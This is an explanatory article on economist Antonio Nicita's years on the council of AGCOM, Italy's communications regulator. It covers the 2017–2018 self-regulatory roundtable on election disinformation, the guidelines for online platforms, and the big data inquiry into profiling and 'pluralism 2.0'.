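# Antonio Nicita at AGCOM: online platforms, pluralism and election disinformation, 2014–2020

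## Nicita's role at AGCOM and the creation of the platform roundtable

Antonio Nicita is an Italian economist and senator. From 2014 to 2020 he sat on the five-member council of the Autorità per le garanzie nelle comunicazioni (AGCOM), Italy's independent regulator of telecommunications, media and post. In those years AGCOM tried to apply rules that Parliament had written for television and the press to Google and Facebook, especially the rules on fairness between parties in election campaigns. It had little legal power over either company, so before the general election of 4 March 2018 it invited platforms, publishers and broadcasters to a technical roundtable to agree on voluntary measures against disinformation. Two of Nicita's colleagues on the council led that work, while Nicita led the work on a joint inquiry into big data and a 2019 regulation on hate speech.

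### Career and election

Nicita is professor of economic policy at LUMSA, a university in Rome and Palermo. According to his biography on the website of PwC Italia, a consultancy, he has also been economic adviser to the president of the Italian competition authority and worked for the Ministry of Communications. After AGCOM, he served in 2021 and 2022 on the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the European Commission's impact assessments. He has been a senator since September 2022.

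The Chamber of Deputies and the Senate each elect two of AGCOM's five members by secret ballot, and each deputy or senator may vote for only one candidate. The prime minister nominates the fifth member, the president, who needs a two-thirds majority in the relevant parliamentary committees. Nicita joined mid-term, after Maurizio Dècina, whom the Chamber had elected in 2012, resigned in September 2013. The Chamber invited candidates to submit their CVs online and elected Nicita on 14 November 2013 with 297 votes, according to the briefing *L'Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni (AGCOM)* (2020). The council's seven-year term ended in July 2019, but a series of decrees kept its members in office into 2020.

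### How the council decides

In November 2017 AGCOM's council consisted of the president, Angelo Marcello Cardani, and the commissioners Antonio Martusciello, Mario Morcellini, Francesco Posteraro and Nicita. AGCOM also has two smaller commissions, each made up of the president and two commissioners. Nicita and Morcellini sat on the infrastructure and networks commission, and Martusciello and Posteraro sat on the services and products commission. The 1997 law that founded AGCOM had assigned political communication to the services commission, which would have left Nicita out. AGCOM had moved the subject to the full council in its internal rules, the *Regolamento concernente l'organizzazione e il funzionamento dell'Autorità per le garanzie nelle comunicazioni* (2017), so all five members had a say.

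Under the same rules, three members make a quorum, and decisions require a majority of those voting. Members vote openly. Abstainers count as present but not as voting, and the president's vote breaks a tie.

For every decision, the president of AGCOM names one or more rapporteurs (*relatori*) from among the members. AGCOM's staff investigate and draft proposals. The rapporteur then opens the council's discussion, presents the findings and the staff's proposals, and puts forward reasoned conclusions for the council to vote on. He also countersigns the final text. A rapporteur has a good deal of influence over how colleagues see a question, but only one vote. His signature identifies him as responsible for bringing the matter to the council. Because only the president and the rapporteurs sign, readers cannot infer from a missing signature whether a commissioner agreed with the decision.

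### Par condicio and its limits

*Par condicio*, Latin for "equal terms", is the Italian name for the rules that give political parties equal access to the media during campaigns. Most of these rules are in Law 28 of 22 February 2000. *Comunicazione politica e Costituzione tra televisione e piattaforme digitali* (Vigevani and Cazzaniga, 2024) traces the law to the television market of its time. The public broadcaster RAI and the private group Mediaset dominated that market, more than 90 per cent of Italians watched television daily, and Mediaset's owner, Silvio Berlusconi, was a leading politician. Having failed to open the market to real competitors, the centre-left majority settled for detailed rules on who could speak on air and for how long.

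AGCOM sets detailed rules for applying the law before each election. *Delibera n. 1/18/CONS* (2018) contains those for the election of 4 March 2018. Until the parties filed their candidates, national private channels had to divide half of their time for political debate equally among the parties and the other half mainly by strength in Parliament. After that date, the coalitions and lists that qualified got equal shares. Channels could also broadcast free messages made by the parties. On television, these ran for one to three minutes and were labelled with the party's name, and no party could have more than two a day on the same channel. News programmes had to be impartial. AGCOM measured each party's speaking time in them every week and could order a channel to correct an imbalance.

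Newspapers had lighter duties. A publisher who wanted to sell space to parties had to announce the offer in advance, make the rates available, give every party the best terms any of them had received, and label each advertisement as an electoral message. No one could publish opinion polls in the last fifteen days before the vote. RAI followed separate rules set by a parliamentary commission.

AGCOM's rules for 2018 applied to private radio and television and to the daily and periodical press, but not to search engines and social networks. Morcellini (2017), in *News online, ecco la via per l'autoregolamentazione delle piattaforme*, wrote that AGCOM had powers over audiovisual and radio services and over newspaper publishers, in print and online, but not over communication spread through the web. It therefore had authority over a newspaper's own site but not over the Facebook feed through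 which a reader reached the article.

The law's age partly explains this. Massimiliano Capitanio, a later AGCOM commissioner, pointed out in Italpress' *Par Condicio, Capitanio (Agcom) "La legge va aggiornata"* that the law dates from 2000 and Facebook from 2004. But just adding social networks to the list of those the law covers would not have been enough. Law 28 divides a fixed amount of airtime and places the duty on a broadcaster that shows everyone the same programme. A social network has no common schedule to divide, since each user sees a different selection.

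The law also poses a constitutional difficulty. The Constitutional Court upheld it in ruling 155 of 2002, relying on television's special power to influence voters and the lack of real pluralism among broadcasters. Vigevani and Cazzaniga ask whether those premises still hold and whether the same scheme suits media that work so differently from television. In July 2023, three years after Nicita left, AGCOM was still asking the government to revise the law.

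### Decision 423/17/CONS

AGCOM created the roundtable through *Delibera n. 423/17/CONS* (2017), dated 6 November 2017, four months before the election. The resolution's reasoning begins with Article 21 of the Italian constitution, on freedom of expression. The Constitutional Court has derived from that article citizens' right to be informed and, with it, the principle of pluralism, under which people should have access to differing sources and views. AGCOM held that these constitutional principles necessarily extend to information on the internet and digital platforms.

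It then went through its own earlier research:

- In an inquiry into internet services and online advertising (decision 19/14/CONS), AGCOM had found that a significant share of users relied on platforms as their primary source of information.
- A follow-up inquiry (decision 146/15/CONS) showed a growing role for social networks, both as a route to the news and as a source for journalists.
- A 2016 report on election campaigns confirmed that Italian voters were using the internet, social networks included, to form an opinion before voting.
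- An inquiry into digital platforms and the information system, which AGCOM had opened in June 2016, was still under way.

These findings support the view that platforms had become important to elections. AGCOM did not cite them as evidence of how much false news Italians saw or whether it affected votes. The decision's discussion of disinformation refers mainly to developments abroad, such as the fact-checking projects that publishers and social networks started in other European countries in 2017, and to resolutions of the Council of Europe's assembly and the European Parliament.

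The council concluded that AGCOM's institutional role called for it to stimulate and coordinate voluntary self-regulation "even in the absence of an explicit provision". Both rapporteurs repeated the point in public that month. AGCOM's *Martusciello, evitare il farweb e garantire anche online correttezza e imparzialità* (2017) summarises a speech in which Martusciello said that the authority had acted without binding rules, and called for national and European action to extend the principles for traditional media to platforms. Morcellini wrote of "moral suasion" and contrasted Italy with France, where a law of October 2016 had required platforms to be transparent and public authorities to supervise their transparency.

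The roundtable was a form of self-regulation, in which companies set and apply their own commitments and the regulator cannot punish a breach. The six guidelines on equal access that it adopted in February 2018 were also self-regulatory, and AGCOM's *Linee guida per la parità di accesso alle piattaforme online* (2018) presents them as self-regulation promoted by the authority. AGCOM turned to co-regulation only later, in the hate speech regulation. Under co-regulation, companies still write their own measures, but they do so within a framework set by a regulator and must report to that regulator.

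The council gave the roundtable the job of exchanging data and good practice. Participants were to compare methods of detecting and preventing disinformation and tools for blocking or removing content. They were also to look at how to monitor the Italian and foreign money that paid for such content, and how to counter campaigns that used fake accounts and online advertising.

This remit went beyond disinformation, since participants might block or remove any content that harmed the "correctness, impartiality and pluralism" of information. Italian law requires broadcasters' news programmes to be impartial, but it places no such duty on ordinary Facebook users, and a partisan post can be true. The remit would have been a serious problem for freedom of expression if the roundtable had had enforcement powers, but it had none. AGCOM left the participants to work out which content the remit covered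 in practice.

Any interested public or private body could take part, and AGCOM specifically invited the large social networks and search engines, press and broadcasting companies, and the media industry's trade associations. The working rules are in an annex, AGCOM's *Modalità di funzionamento del tavolo tecnico per la garanzia del pluralismo* (2017). Applicants had ten days from publication to ask for a place and could apply later if they gave reasons. The directors of AGCOM's audiovisual content department and of its economics and statistics service coordinated the work, with a secretariat from their own staff. Any participant could propose topics. The roundtable could promote codes of conduct and draft proposals and opinions, which then went to the council. The rules did not oblige companies to hand over data or let anyone check what they reported.

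### The first meeting

AGCOM announced the roundtable on 16 November 2017 in *Istituito tavolo tecnico per contrastare disinformazione online* (2017), and it first met on 4 December at the authority's Rome office. Google, Facebook and Wikipedia attended, along with representatives of the main press and broadcasting groups and their trade associations. AGCOM's press release *Via ai lavori del tavolo su disinformazione online* lists 27 members, and Twitter is not among them. The members included RAI, Mediaset, La7 and Sky Italia, the news agencies AGI and Adnkronos, the fact-checking site Pagella Politica, the journalists' professional order and union, several advertising bodies, and a special unit of the Guardia di Finanza, the Italian financial police.

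Most of the members came from industries that AGCOM already regulated or from related businesses. Consumer groups and researchers joined later. The Nexa Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at the Politecnico di Torino, joined at AGCOM's request after a project on pluralism in election campaigns. A later list from AGCOM (2019) has 42 names, including Nexa, several consumer associations and the search engine Qwant, but still not Twitter.

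AGCOM planned a first phase of work before the election campaign opened, with separate groups to follow on consumer brands, health and gambling. In a statement for the press release, Facebook said that the roundtable would help to clarify and strengthen the procedures for parties and authorities to report content that broke Italian law or the company's own standards. Google listed what it was already doing, such as adjusting its algorithms to favour authoritative content and labelling fact-checks in its search results. Neither company offered in its statement to let outsiders examine its systems. The newspaper publishers' federation, Fieg, argued that professional journalism was the first barrier against false news.

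### Nicita's part in the roundtable

Martusciello and Morcellini were the rapporteurs for the decision of 6 November. Nicita took part as a member of the council, with one vote in five. The decision does not list attendance or votes, or include what he said. The council's minutes, which the secretariat keeps, should record who was present and the main points of the discussion.

There is no sign that Nicita had a larger role in setting up the roundtable. AGCOM did not mention him in the decision, the annex or its announcements of the roundtable and the first meeting. AGCOM's *Disinformazione, tavolo tecnico approva le linee guida per la parità di accesso* (2018) lists Martusciello as giving the introduction and Morcellini the closing remarks at the second plenary, on 1 February 2018, and does not mention Nicita. He was also not the rapporteur for the par condicio rules for the same election,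 as Cardani presented them himself.

He had, however, spoken about online misinformation three and a half weeks before the council's decision. At a conference of regulators in Brussels on 12 October 2017, he blamed it partly on "filter bubbles" and "echo chambers", in which people mostly meet views like their own, and partly on profiling, which means inferring a person's traits or opinions from data to choose what they are shown. He welcomed immediate self-regulation by the platforms but wanted independent third parties to observe what the companies did and what effect it had. AGCOM's press release, *Nicita, su OTT regolatori siano osservatori indipendenti dell'autoregolazione degli OTT* (2017), records this as a commissioner's speech and does not establish that he influenced the decision. The roundtable had no procedure for the independent checks he had asked for.

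One document does connect Nicita with the roundtable's own activities. In spring 2019, AGCOM organised training days for journalists in Rome, Milan and Naples as part of the initiative. The programme for Naples on 13 June, AGCOM's *Strumenti e metodi di contrasto alla disinformazione online* (2019), lists Nicita as opening the day with a talk on its aims and on support for journalists, and Posteraro as closing it. Neither was a rapporteur for the roundtable.

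## The 2018 election guidelines and what came of them

The roundtable adopted its guidelines on equal access on 1 February 2018, 31 days before the general election. In the preamble, AGCOM held that the general principles behind the par condicio law applied to every medium, including platforms, but in the first point it accepted that the law's detailed airtime rules could not be applied to platforms.

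### The six points

AGCOM worded some points much more firmly than others, and only some of them concern the platforms' own conduct.

1. Equal access: AGCOM called it "necessary" for platforms, Google and Facebook in particular, to offer all parties their tools for political communication on the same terms. It was also necessary to tell the main parties which tools existed, so that each could decide whether to use them. Companies kept "wide margins of autonomy" in how they did this, and were to follow the principles of the law "where possible".
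2. Labelling of advertisements: AGCOM stressed the "need", where possible, for parties to mark their paid messages as electoral and to name the party that had commissioned them, as in newspapers. If the label did not fit on the advertisement, it could go on the website behind the link.
3. Illegal content and opinion polls: AGCOM described as "particularly urgent" the need to agree on how to use existing tools against unlawful messages, such as defamation of a candidate or doctored footage that attributed false statements to someone. It would also "be necessary" to find a procedure for AGCOM to report polls published in the last 15 days before the vote. The law already banned such polls, but the participants still had to work out the procedure.
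4. Institutional accounts: the law restricts communication by public bodies during campaigns. AGCOM suggested that this ban "may well" cover their social media accounts too. It was interpreting an existing duty of public bodies, and platforms had nothing to do under this point.
5. Pre-vote silence: AGCOM thought it "desirable" for parties to avoid campaigning on platforms on election day and the day before. This was only a hope.
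6. Fact-checking: AGCOM "recommends" that Google and Facebook strengthen the projects they had already presented at the roundtable. This point is one sentence long and sets no targets.

Even the word "necessary" in the guidelines created no legal duty. Two lawyers, Apa and Frigerio, classed the text as "soft law" without specific legal value in *Self-regulatory guidelines for online platforms for next general elections* (2018). Their English summary is stricter in places than AGCOM's Italian text. For example, they write that platforms should prevent parties from campaigning during the electoral silence, whereas the Italian text is about what the parties themselves should do.

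The guidelines also covered less than the television rules, which dealt with the airtime each party actually received. Online, AGCOM wanted parties to have the same tools, but the guidelines did not deal with spending or how platforms rank posts, which can lead parties with the same tools to reach very different numbers of people. The labelling point applied only to advertisements bought by parties or other political contestants, not to those bought by supporters or by anyone abroad.

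### A poll and an advertisement

Suppose a Facebook user posted the results of a new poll on 22 February 2018, ten days before the vote, when the ban was in force. Under the third point, AGCOM could report the post to Facebook once the two had agreed on a procedure, but would then have to rely on the company to act. It could not treat Facebook like a newspaper that had printed the poll. The media law journal MediaLaws pointed out that the EU's e-commerce directive and the Italian decree implementing it limit internet companies' liability for what their users post, which makes the ban hard to enforce against them.

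If a party had run an advertisement on Facebook on Saturday 3 March, the eve of the vote, it could have satisfied the second point by labelling the advertisement, but running it at all would have gone against the fifth. A private television channel could not lawfully have broadcast the same advertisement. AGCOM had planned no reporting procedure for this case. According to MediaLaws, the ban on last-minute campaigning seemed applicable online, like the ban on polls, but the roundtable had read it as not directly enforceable there. AGCOM could therefore only appeal to the party's restraint over the advertisement, whereas it could cite a clear prohibition in objecting to the poll.

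### The working groups and the companies' offers

The same meeting set up five working groups. AGCOM listed their subjects:

- methods of classifying and detecting online disinformation
- systems for monitoring the Italian and foreign advertising money that finances fake content
- the organisation, techniques, tools and effects of fact-checking
- media literacy
- information campaigns for consumers.

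With a month to go, the groups had little chance of affecting the election. AGCOM later defined online disinformation in a technical report produced as part of the roundtable's work. *News vs. fake nel sistema dell'informazione* (AGCOM, 2018) summarises the definition as content that is false, "contagious" (able to pass on emotions or influence behaviour) and created with intent to deceive. The content must also have a political or economic motive, mass distribution and a potential effect on pluralism. This definition excludes satire and honest mistakes, and is much narrower than the roundtable's original remit.

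For the campaign, Facebook ran an information drive on its Italian users' pages about how to spot false news. Google promoted fact-checking and presented initiatives for parties that wanted to use its platform. Facebook had also begun working with the fact-checkers of Pagella Politica in January 2018, according to AGCOM's evidence to a parliamentary hearing, *Audizione dell'Autorità per le garanzie nelle comunicazioni* (Cardani, 2020). These measures gave voters and parties some help but did not let AGCOM see which political messages users had received, or why.

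### The requests to Facebook

After the vote, but before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, AGCOM requested information on the services and tools that Facebook had made available to users and parties during the campaign. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had acquired Facebook users' data, collected through a personality quiz, to profile voters.

On 20 March AGCOM sent Facebook a second request for information, about third parties' use of data analytics for political communication. AGCOM explained in *Richieste informazioni a Facebook sull'impiego di data analytics da parte di terzi* that outside developers' apps on Facebook could collect enough data for campaigns to choose audiences by their psychological and social traits and political leanings. It added that political actors in Italy appeared to have commissioned such techniques in 2012, but did not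 name them.

Stephen Deadman, Facebook's deputy chief global privacy officer, told the news agency ANSA the next day that the company welcomed the opportunity to respond. He led the delegation that met AGCOM on 3 May, two months after the election. Facebook, which had taken part in the roundtable from the start, had sent some answers by then. According to AGCOM's *Incontro con Facebook e aggiornamento delle informazioni richieste sulle attività della piattaforma* (2018), the authority told the delegation that it urgently needed more information to complete them, and it planned another meeting for the following weeks.

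### The "Candidati" tool

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, had more success, since it could investigate how Facebook handled personal data and prohibit unlawful uses. *Cambridge Analytica*, the statement that closed its inquiry, reported that the quiz app's data on Italians had not reached Cambridge Analytica. The processing was still unlawful, because users had not received proper information or given specific consent.

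The inquiry also found that Facebook had installed a product called "Candidati" (candidates) on its platform for the March 2018 election. Voters who entered their address received information on the candidates in their district and their programmes. Facebook maintained that it had not recorded users' political orientation, but it had kept the log files for 90 days and then extracted from them what the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali described as unspecified "aggregate matrixes". On election day, Facebook also showed users a message inviting them to share whether they had voted and to comment on the importance of voting.

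Facebook's data policy didn't list either function among the purposes for which it used data. The company relied on the general consent people give when they sign up. The privacy authority considered this inadequate, especially since whether someone has voted is sensitive information. It banned Facebook from processing the data further and reserved the right to impose fines.

The authority did not find that Facebook had used "Candidati" to favour a party or sway anyone's vote. A tool that gives every voter the list of local candidates fits the spirit of the first guideline. But the roundtable had considered only whether each party could use such tools on equal terms, and it had no guideline on what a platform might learn about voters who used them.

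### Measuring fake content

In November 2018 AGCOM published its own measurements of how much fake content Italian sources had produced before, during and after the campaign. Its staff used a database of about 35 million newspaper articles, television and radio items, posts and tweets from some 1,800 sources, covering April 2016 to August 2018. The sources included 335 websites, Facebook pages and Twitter accounts that specialised debunkers, such as butac.it and bufale.net, had listed as disinformation sources. AGCOM counted all content from these 335 sources as fake.

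Until August 2017 fake content made up about 1 per cent of all the documents and 2 per cent of those published online. Over the next twelve months these shares averaged about 6 and 10 per cent. Fake content peaked when the campaign began, around the vote and while the new government was being formed. Real news also increased in this period, but more slowly. AGCOM then analysed what the listed websites published from January to August 2018 with a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share. Politics and government was the largest of the nine main topics.

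The staff recognised in a footnote that the percentages need careful reading. They counted true stories from the listed sources as fake, which inflates the percentages. They left out false stories from mainstream outlets, ordinary users and sites missing from the lists, which lowers them. The staff thought the result was probably an underestimate, but they did not check how many of the counted items were false.

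The study is good evidence that known disinformation sources were unusually active around the election. It is weaker evidence of the campaign's effect on them, because their output had already risen in September 2017, before the roundtable existed. AGCOM wrote of a risk that false information would influence votes but did not measure whether it had. Fake content peaked just after the guidelines' adoption, but the figures can't show whether the guidelines worked, because no one knows how much there would have been without them.

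One part of the study bears directly on the guidelines. AGCOM had commissioned Walter Quattrociocchi, a researcher on online misinformation, to analyse how people interact with news on social media. In his data on Facebook pages that debunk false stories, users who mainly followed conspiracy content gave only 7 per cent of the likes and 4 per cent of the comments. After their first contact with a debunking post, these users liked conspiracy posts about as much as before and commented on them more. This before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the correction caused the change. Still, the data suggest that fact-checking, the one measure AGCOM had expressly recommended to Google and Facebook, hardly reached the people most exposed to false stories.

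### Was self-regulation enough?

AGCOM's *Nicita, necessaria una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* quotes Nicita as welcoming "important forms of collaboration" with companies such as Google and Facebook at a conference on artificial intelligence in Brussels on 24 April 2018. But he said that major companies, including Twitter, were still missing from the roundtable, and that "in this, self-regulation shows its limits."

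He was right about the weakness, because a company could avoid the commitments by staying away and AGCOM could do nothing about it. The guidelines name only Google and Facebook, although AGCOM's study of disinformation included Twitter accounts. Taking part did not guarantee full cooperation, however. Nine days after Nicita praised Facebook's cooperation, AGCOM told the company that its answers were incomplete. He praised the companies for their part in discussing regulation and did not claim that the guidelines had changed what voters saw.

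The main defence of the roundtable is that AGCOM had no law to apply and an election was weeks away. MediaLaws called the guidelines an "admirable effort" to bring some clarity to a grey area until Parliament acted. AGCOM went further and described the roundtable as unique in the world, which may have been true of a forum convened by a communications regulator but is little evidence of results.

The legal scholar Donatella Morana gives the fullest assessment in *La "legislazione di contorno" del voto referendario* (2018). She considered two alternatives to the guidelines and rejected both. In her view, lifting the television rules would have defeated their sound purpose. Extending strict rules to the internet would have been technically difficult for a single country, and the public would probably have seen it as censorship.

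She had a recent example of a more forceful approach in the "red button" protocol, which the interior minister had introduced in January 2018 to let internet users report supposed fake news to the postal police. In March David Kaye, the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged the government to reconsider the protocol because it could severely restrict free expression. A voluntary agreement was safer than having police officers check facts during a campaign.

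Morana nonetheless recognised that, without penalties, the guidelines depended almost entirely on "goodwill". Italy had already tried this method with a 2003 code on internet use by children, which service providers had signed. The code fell short of its promoters' hopes and lapsed when the committee responsible for it was abolished.

In partial defence of the guidelines, Morana argued that a party had a political reason to comply, because its opponents could use a breach to portray it as disloyal or unreliable. This is plausible for a public post on the eve of the vote, but less so for targeted advertising. Cardani later told Parliament that "dark ads" appear only to the selected audience, so a false message can pass unnoticed by everyone else. Opponents who never see an advertisement cannot use it against the party. Morana's argument also does much less to explain why a platform would comply.

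### The commitments of 2019 and 2020

AGCOM built on the guidelines in its rules for the European elections of May 2019 (decision 94/19/CONS). At a hearing in June 2020, Cardani said these rules "codified" the positive experience of the guidelines that Facebook and Google had adopted. But he also asked Parliament for specific powers to verify whether platforms complied with codes of this kind, so the 2019 rules had evidently not given AGCOM the means to do so.

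The authority improved its own monitoring in the meantime. Around the 2019 elections it launched an experimental observatory on online disinformation. In February 2020 it approved a permanent monitoring system, with regular reports planned on the platforms' measures against disinformation and on parties' access to their tools.

During the Covid-19 epidemic, AGCOM opened a new roundtable on platforms and big data. Google, Facebook and TikTok responded with documents on what they were already doing, such as supporting public health communication and enforcing their own policies on disinformation. Facebook also proposed a fact-checking service on WhatsApp, which started on 2 April 2020. Users could forward a suspicious text, image or recording to a dedicated number, and Facta, a unit set up by Pagella Politica, would investigate and reply. The fact-checkers alone were responsible for their conclusions.

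AGCOM again called the project unique in the world, and reserved the right to monitor how well it worked. Facta checked only what users chose to send in and removed nothing, so the project avoided one of the main dangers of content moderation. But relying on users' submissions also meant that it could help only people who already doubted a message.

### Regulation 2024/900 in Italy

Binding rules on online political advertising came from the European Union in Regulation 2024/900, which dates from March 2024 and has mostly applied since autumn 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Under the regulation, as Acocella (2025) explains in *Il sistema di enforcement della disciplina in materia di pubblicità politica*, political advertisements must carry labels and transparency notices, and the use of personal data to target them is limited.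 The European Commission is also to set up a public register of political advertisements that appear online.

The regulation closes some of the gaps in the 2018 guidelines. It covers messages by or on behalf of a political actor, and messages from anyone else intended to influence an election, a referendum or a law. Its duties apply to companies that provide advertising services, and those based outside the EU must appoint a legal representative inside it. Individuals can file complaints, and authorities can impose penalties. Under the regulation, Italy and other member states cannot set stricter or looser transparency rules of their own.

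The Commission assesses whether very large platforms and search engines meet their obligations towards the European register, while each member state designates national authorities to enforce much of the rest. AGCOM's powers over political advertising on platforms therefore depend partly on which tasks Italy assigns to it rather than to other bodies, such as the privacy authority.

The regulation covers paid political messages and leaves Italy's equal-airtime rules in place. For the constitutional referendum of 22 and 23 March 2026, AGCOM adopted *Delibera n. 37/26/CONS* (2026), whose preamble cites Regulation 2024/900 and the 2017 decision that created the roundtable. Its first article applies the rules to private radio and television and to the press, as in 2018. Private national broadcasters had to divide their time for political debate equally between supporters and opponents of the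 reform, and the ban on publishing polls in the last 15 days before the vote remained in force.

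## The big data inquiry and Nicita's case for auditing platforms

Five months before it set up the roundtable, AGCOM opened an inquiry into big data, the very large and varied sets of data that companies collect and analyse at high speed. It worked with the privacy authority and the competition authority, the Autorità garante della concorrenza e del mercato (AGCM). Nicita was AGCOM's rapporteur, and he and Cardani signed the decision of 30 May 2017 that opened the inquiry, AGCOM's *Avvio di un'indagine conoscitiva sui big data* (2017).

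The three authorities worked together because the same data can give a company market power, expose people's private lives and influence which news they see. They were to identify problems and outline rules for competition, privacy, consumer protection and pluralism. As a fact-finding inquiry, it could lead to recommendations but not to orders or fines.

### From personal data to the news

AGCOM's argument about pluralism has four steps:

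1. Users give data. People who use apps, search engines and social networks leave a record of where they go, what they read and whom they know. Many of these services are free, and the companies make money from the data instead.
2. Data feed profiling. According to AGCOM's *Big data* (2018), the inquiry's interim report, psychometric techniques can reveal a person's political orientation from a small amount of data that is not itself personal.
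3. Profiling selects the news. A social network's algorithm ranks posts for each user by signals such as friends' posts, reactions and comments more than by journalistic quality or public interest.
4. Selection can narrow the views a person meets. In the 2017 decision AGCOM warned of echo chambers and of false impressions, including on medical questions.

AGCOM and Nicita used the phrase "pluralism 2.0" for pluralism under these conditions. Older pluralism rules deal with supply, such as who owns the television channels and which parties appear on them. But a country can have hundreds of independent news outlets while an algorithm shows a citizen articles from only a few. Pluralism 2.0 therefore also concerns what reaches each person.

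Each step needs its own evidence. People may well exchange their data for services without becoming more partisan as a result.

### The study of Google Play apps

AGCOM's main original research for the interim report concerned the first step. Its economists worked with engineers at La Sapienza University in Rome to study 1,135,700 apps from Google Play, the app store for Android phones. They recorded each app's price, downloads and user ratings, and the permissions it requested, such as access to the phone's location or contacts.

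AGCOM said the sample covered about 80 per cent of the apps on Google Play. That share was correct for an earlier period, since slides by Delmastro, head of AGCOM's economics and statistics service, describe the apps as those present in 2015. By February 2017 the store had 2.7 million apps.

| | Free apps | Paid apps |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 977,244 | 158,456 |
| Average number of permissions | 6.4 | 3.8 |
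| Average number giving access to user information | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Share with more than 1,000 downloads | about 28% | about 4% |

The economists then asked whether users avoid apps that want their data. They estimated this model:

ln(downloads) = α + βD + θX + ε

D is 1 if an app requests at least one permission that involves user information, and 0 otherwise. X stands for other features that could affect demand, including price, rating, number of reviews, category and total number of permissions. ε is the variation the model does not explain. If β is negative, apps that request user information have fewer downloads than apps that are similar in those other respects. AGCOM found that they had about 5 per cent fewer downloads. Requests for location or for access to communications were associated with fewer downloads, but requests for full network access were associated with more.

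A second model estimated the probability that an app charges a price. Apps that requested user information were less likely to charge, as were apps that requested the phone's location. Permissions to read messages or a user's profile made no clear difference.

These results support the idea of an implicit trade in data. Developers who charge nothing ask for more data, and users behave as if handing it over were a loss. The two sides never agree on a price for the data, and users rarely know what else a company will do with it. When AGCOM presented the report on 8 June 2018, Nicita said it confirmed "the existence of an implicit price" for data, according to AGCOM's *Nicita, dalla ricerca sui big data importanti conclusioni sulle relazioni tra prezzi* (2018). The study did not estimate that price in euros.

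The 5 per cent figure should be treated with caution. AGCOM compared existing apps and did not run an experiment, so the permissions may not be what put users off. The category of user information was also broad. It included full network access, which 82 per cent of the apps requested, so AGCOM was comparing a large majority of apps with a small minority. A permission shows only what an app can read, and its developer may not collect or sell the data.

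AGCOM's *Big data, dal prezzo implicito dei dati profilati al pluralismo 2.0* nonetheless attributed "general relevance" to the result for digital exchanges of data. That claim was too broad for a study of one app store. The dataset also had no information on what news people saw or what they believed, so it could not be used to measure any effect on opinion.

### Evidence on opinion

For the later steps, AGCOM relied mostly on other people's research. It cited an experiment by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), who changed the amount of emotional content in the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive and more negative posts.

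AGCOM also described an experiment that Bond and colleagues (2012) ran on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million Facebook users saw a message that encouraged them to vote and showed pictures of friends who said they had voted. Two much smaller groups saw either the message without the pictures or no message at all. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message with pictures produced 340,000 additional votes, 280,000 of them indirectly, through the recipients' friends.

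Both experiments are good evidence that what a platform displays can change what people do. AGCOM drew a stronger conclusion, that exposure to messages on platforms can influence opinions and even decide elections. But Bond and colleagues measured turnout, and estimated an effect of 0.14 per cent of the electorate. That effect could decide only a very close election, and only if the message brought out more of one side's voters. Neither experiment tested whether a personalised feed narrows the range of views people see.

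Some of the research AGCOM cited counts against the fourth step. Studies of the debates on Brexit and Italy's 2016 constitutional referendum had found similar polarisation on social networks with different algorithms. This suggests that users' choices, such as whom they follow, contribute a great deal to polarisation. Algorithms may still contribute too, because different systems may favour the same kinds of posts.

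### How Italians got their news

AGCOM had better evidence on how many people got their news through platforms. For AGCOM's *Report on the Consumption of Information* (2018), the research company GfK Italia surveyed a representative sample of more than 14,000 people in 2017. Morcellini was the rapporteur, according to the launch programme, AGCOM's *Presentazione del Rapporto sul consumo di informazione* (2018).

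The survey found that 54.5 per cent of Italians got news through what AGCOM called algorithmic sources, mainly search engines and social networks, which each reached 36.5 per cent. The websites or apps of publishers and broadcasters were used by 39.4 per cent. Television was still the main source of information for 48.2 per cent of the population, compared with 26.3 per cent for the internet as a whole.

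Fewer than 24 per cent of the people who used social networks for news considered them reliable. Many also came across news there by chance, and AGCOM thought they might not realise where it came from.

People with strong political leanings were especially likely to use the internet to decide how to vote. AGCOM recognised that polarisation already affected which medium people chose, before any algorithm ranked their news. A survey taken at one time cannot separate this effect from the influence of the feed.

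Reliance on digital sources has since grown. In his 2026 address to Parliament, AGCOM's president said that digital media now largely prevail over traditional media for news, especially among younger people (AGCOM, 2026). Television, radio and print are still among the sources Italians consider most reliable, according to *L'Agcom gli italiani usano sempre meno la tv per informarsi*, an opinion piece in La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana.

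### The Google ruling of February 2018

Nicita's public case for more powers began with a dispute about revenue. In 2013 AGCOM had extended media companies' annual reporting duty to businesses that sell online advertising, including those based abroad. Google objected that it was neither a publisher nor a broadcaster, that its advertising contracts were with an Irish company and that the 1996 law behind the duty did not cover it.

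TAR Lazio (2018), the regional administrative court in Rome, rejected the challenge on 14 February 2018. Italian law bars any media company from earning more than 20 per cent of the sector's total revenue. A 2012 amendment had added the advertising income of search engines and social platforms to that total, so AGCOM could not check compliance with the limit without Google's figures. The court said the 1996 law did not mention online advertising because it was still rare at the time. It added that Google had to report only the revenue it earned in Italy, and had not proved that doing so would be especially difficult or expensive.

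Nicita welcomed the ruling in an interview listed under 15 February in Key4biz's *Archivio Tag*. In the version published by Blitz Quotidiano, he said the ruling left AGCOM without "alibis" for its caution towards the big internet companies. Asked whether AGCOM could now obtain other data of public interest, he said this was a discussion to be opened. AGCOM would have to act proportionately and show, for example on health, that the public interest outweighed a company's legitimate use of the data.

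Nicita was right to treat this as an open question. The reporting form covered the company's details and its revenue for the previous year. The ruling gave AGCOM a better view of Google's share of the advertising market, but no access to the systems that rank search results.

### Algorithms and the companies' replies

Nicita turned to those systems in his Brussels speech of 24 April 2018, the day before the European Commission was due to announce its strategy on artificial intelligence. He called for an Italian strategy with priorities in health, information, transport and public policy. According to AGCOM, he also wanted research into how algorithms affect how search engines and social networks select information. At this stage he asked for study and debate but did not mention powers of inspection.

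Google and Facebook answered some of these concerns on 8 June, at the conference where AGCOM presented its interim report. DIMT's *Big Data* summarises the speeches. Andrea Stazi of Google said that people could use its services without sharing data, but got better services if they shared it. He also warned that limiting algorithms in advance could endanger fundamental freedoms, and that no one could act as a custodian of truth.

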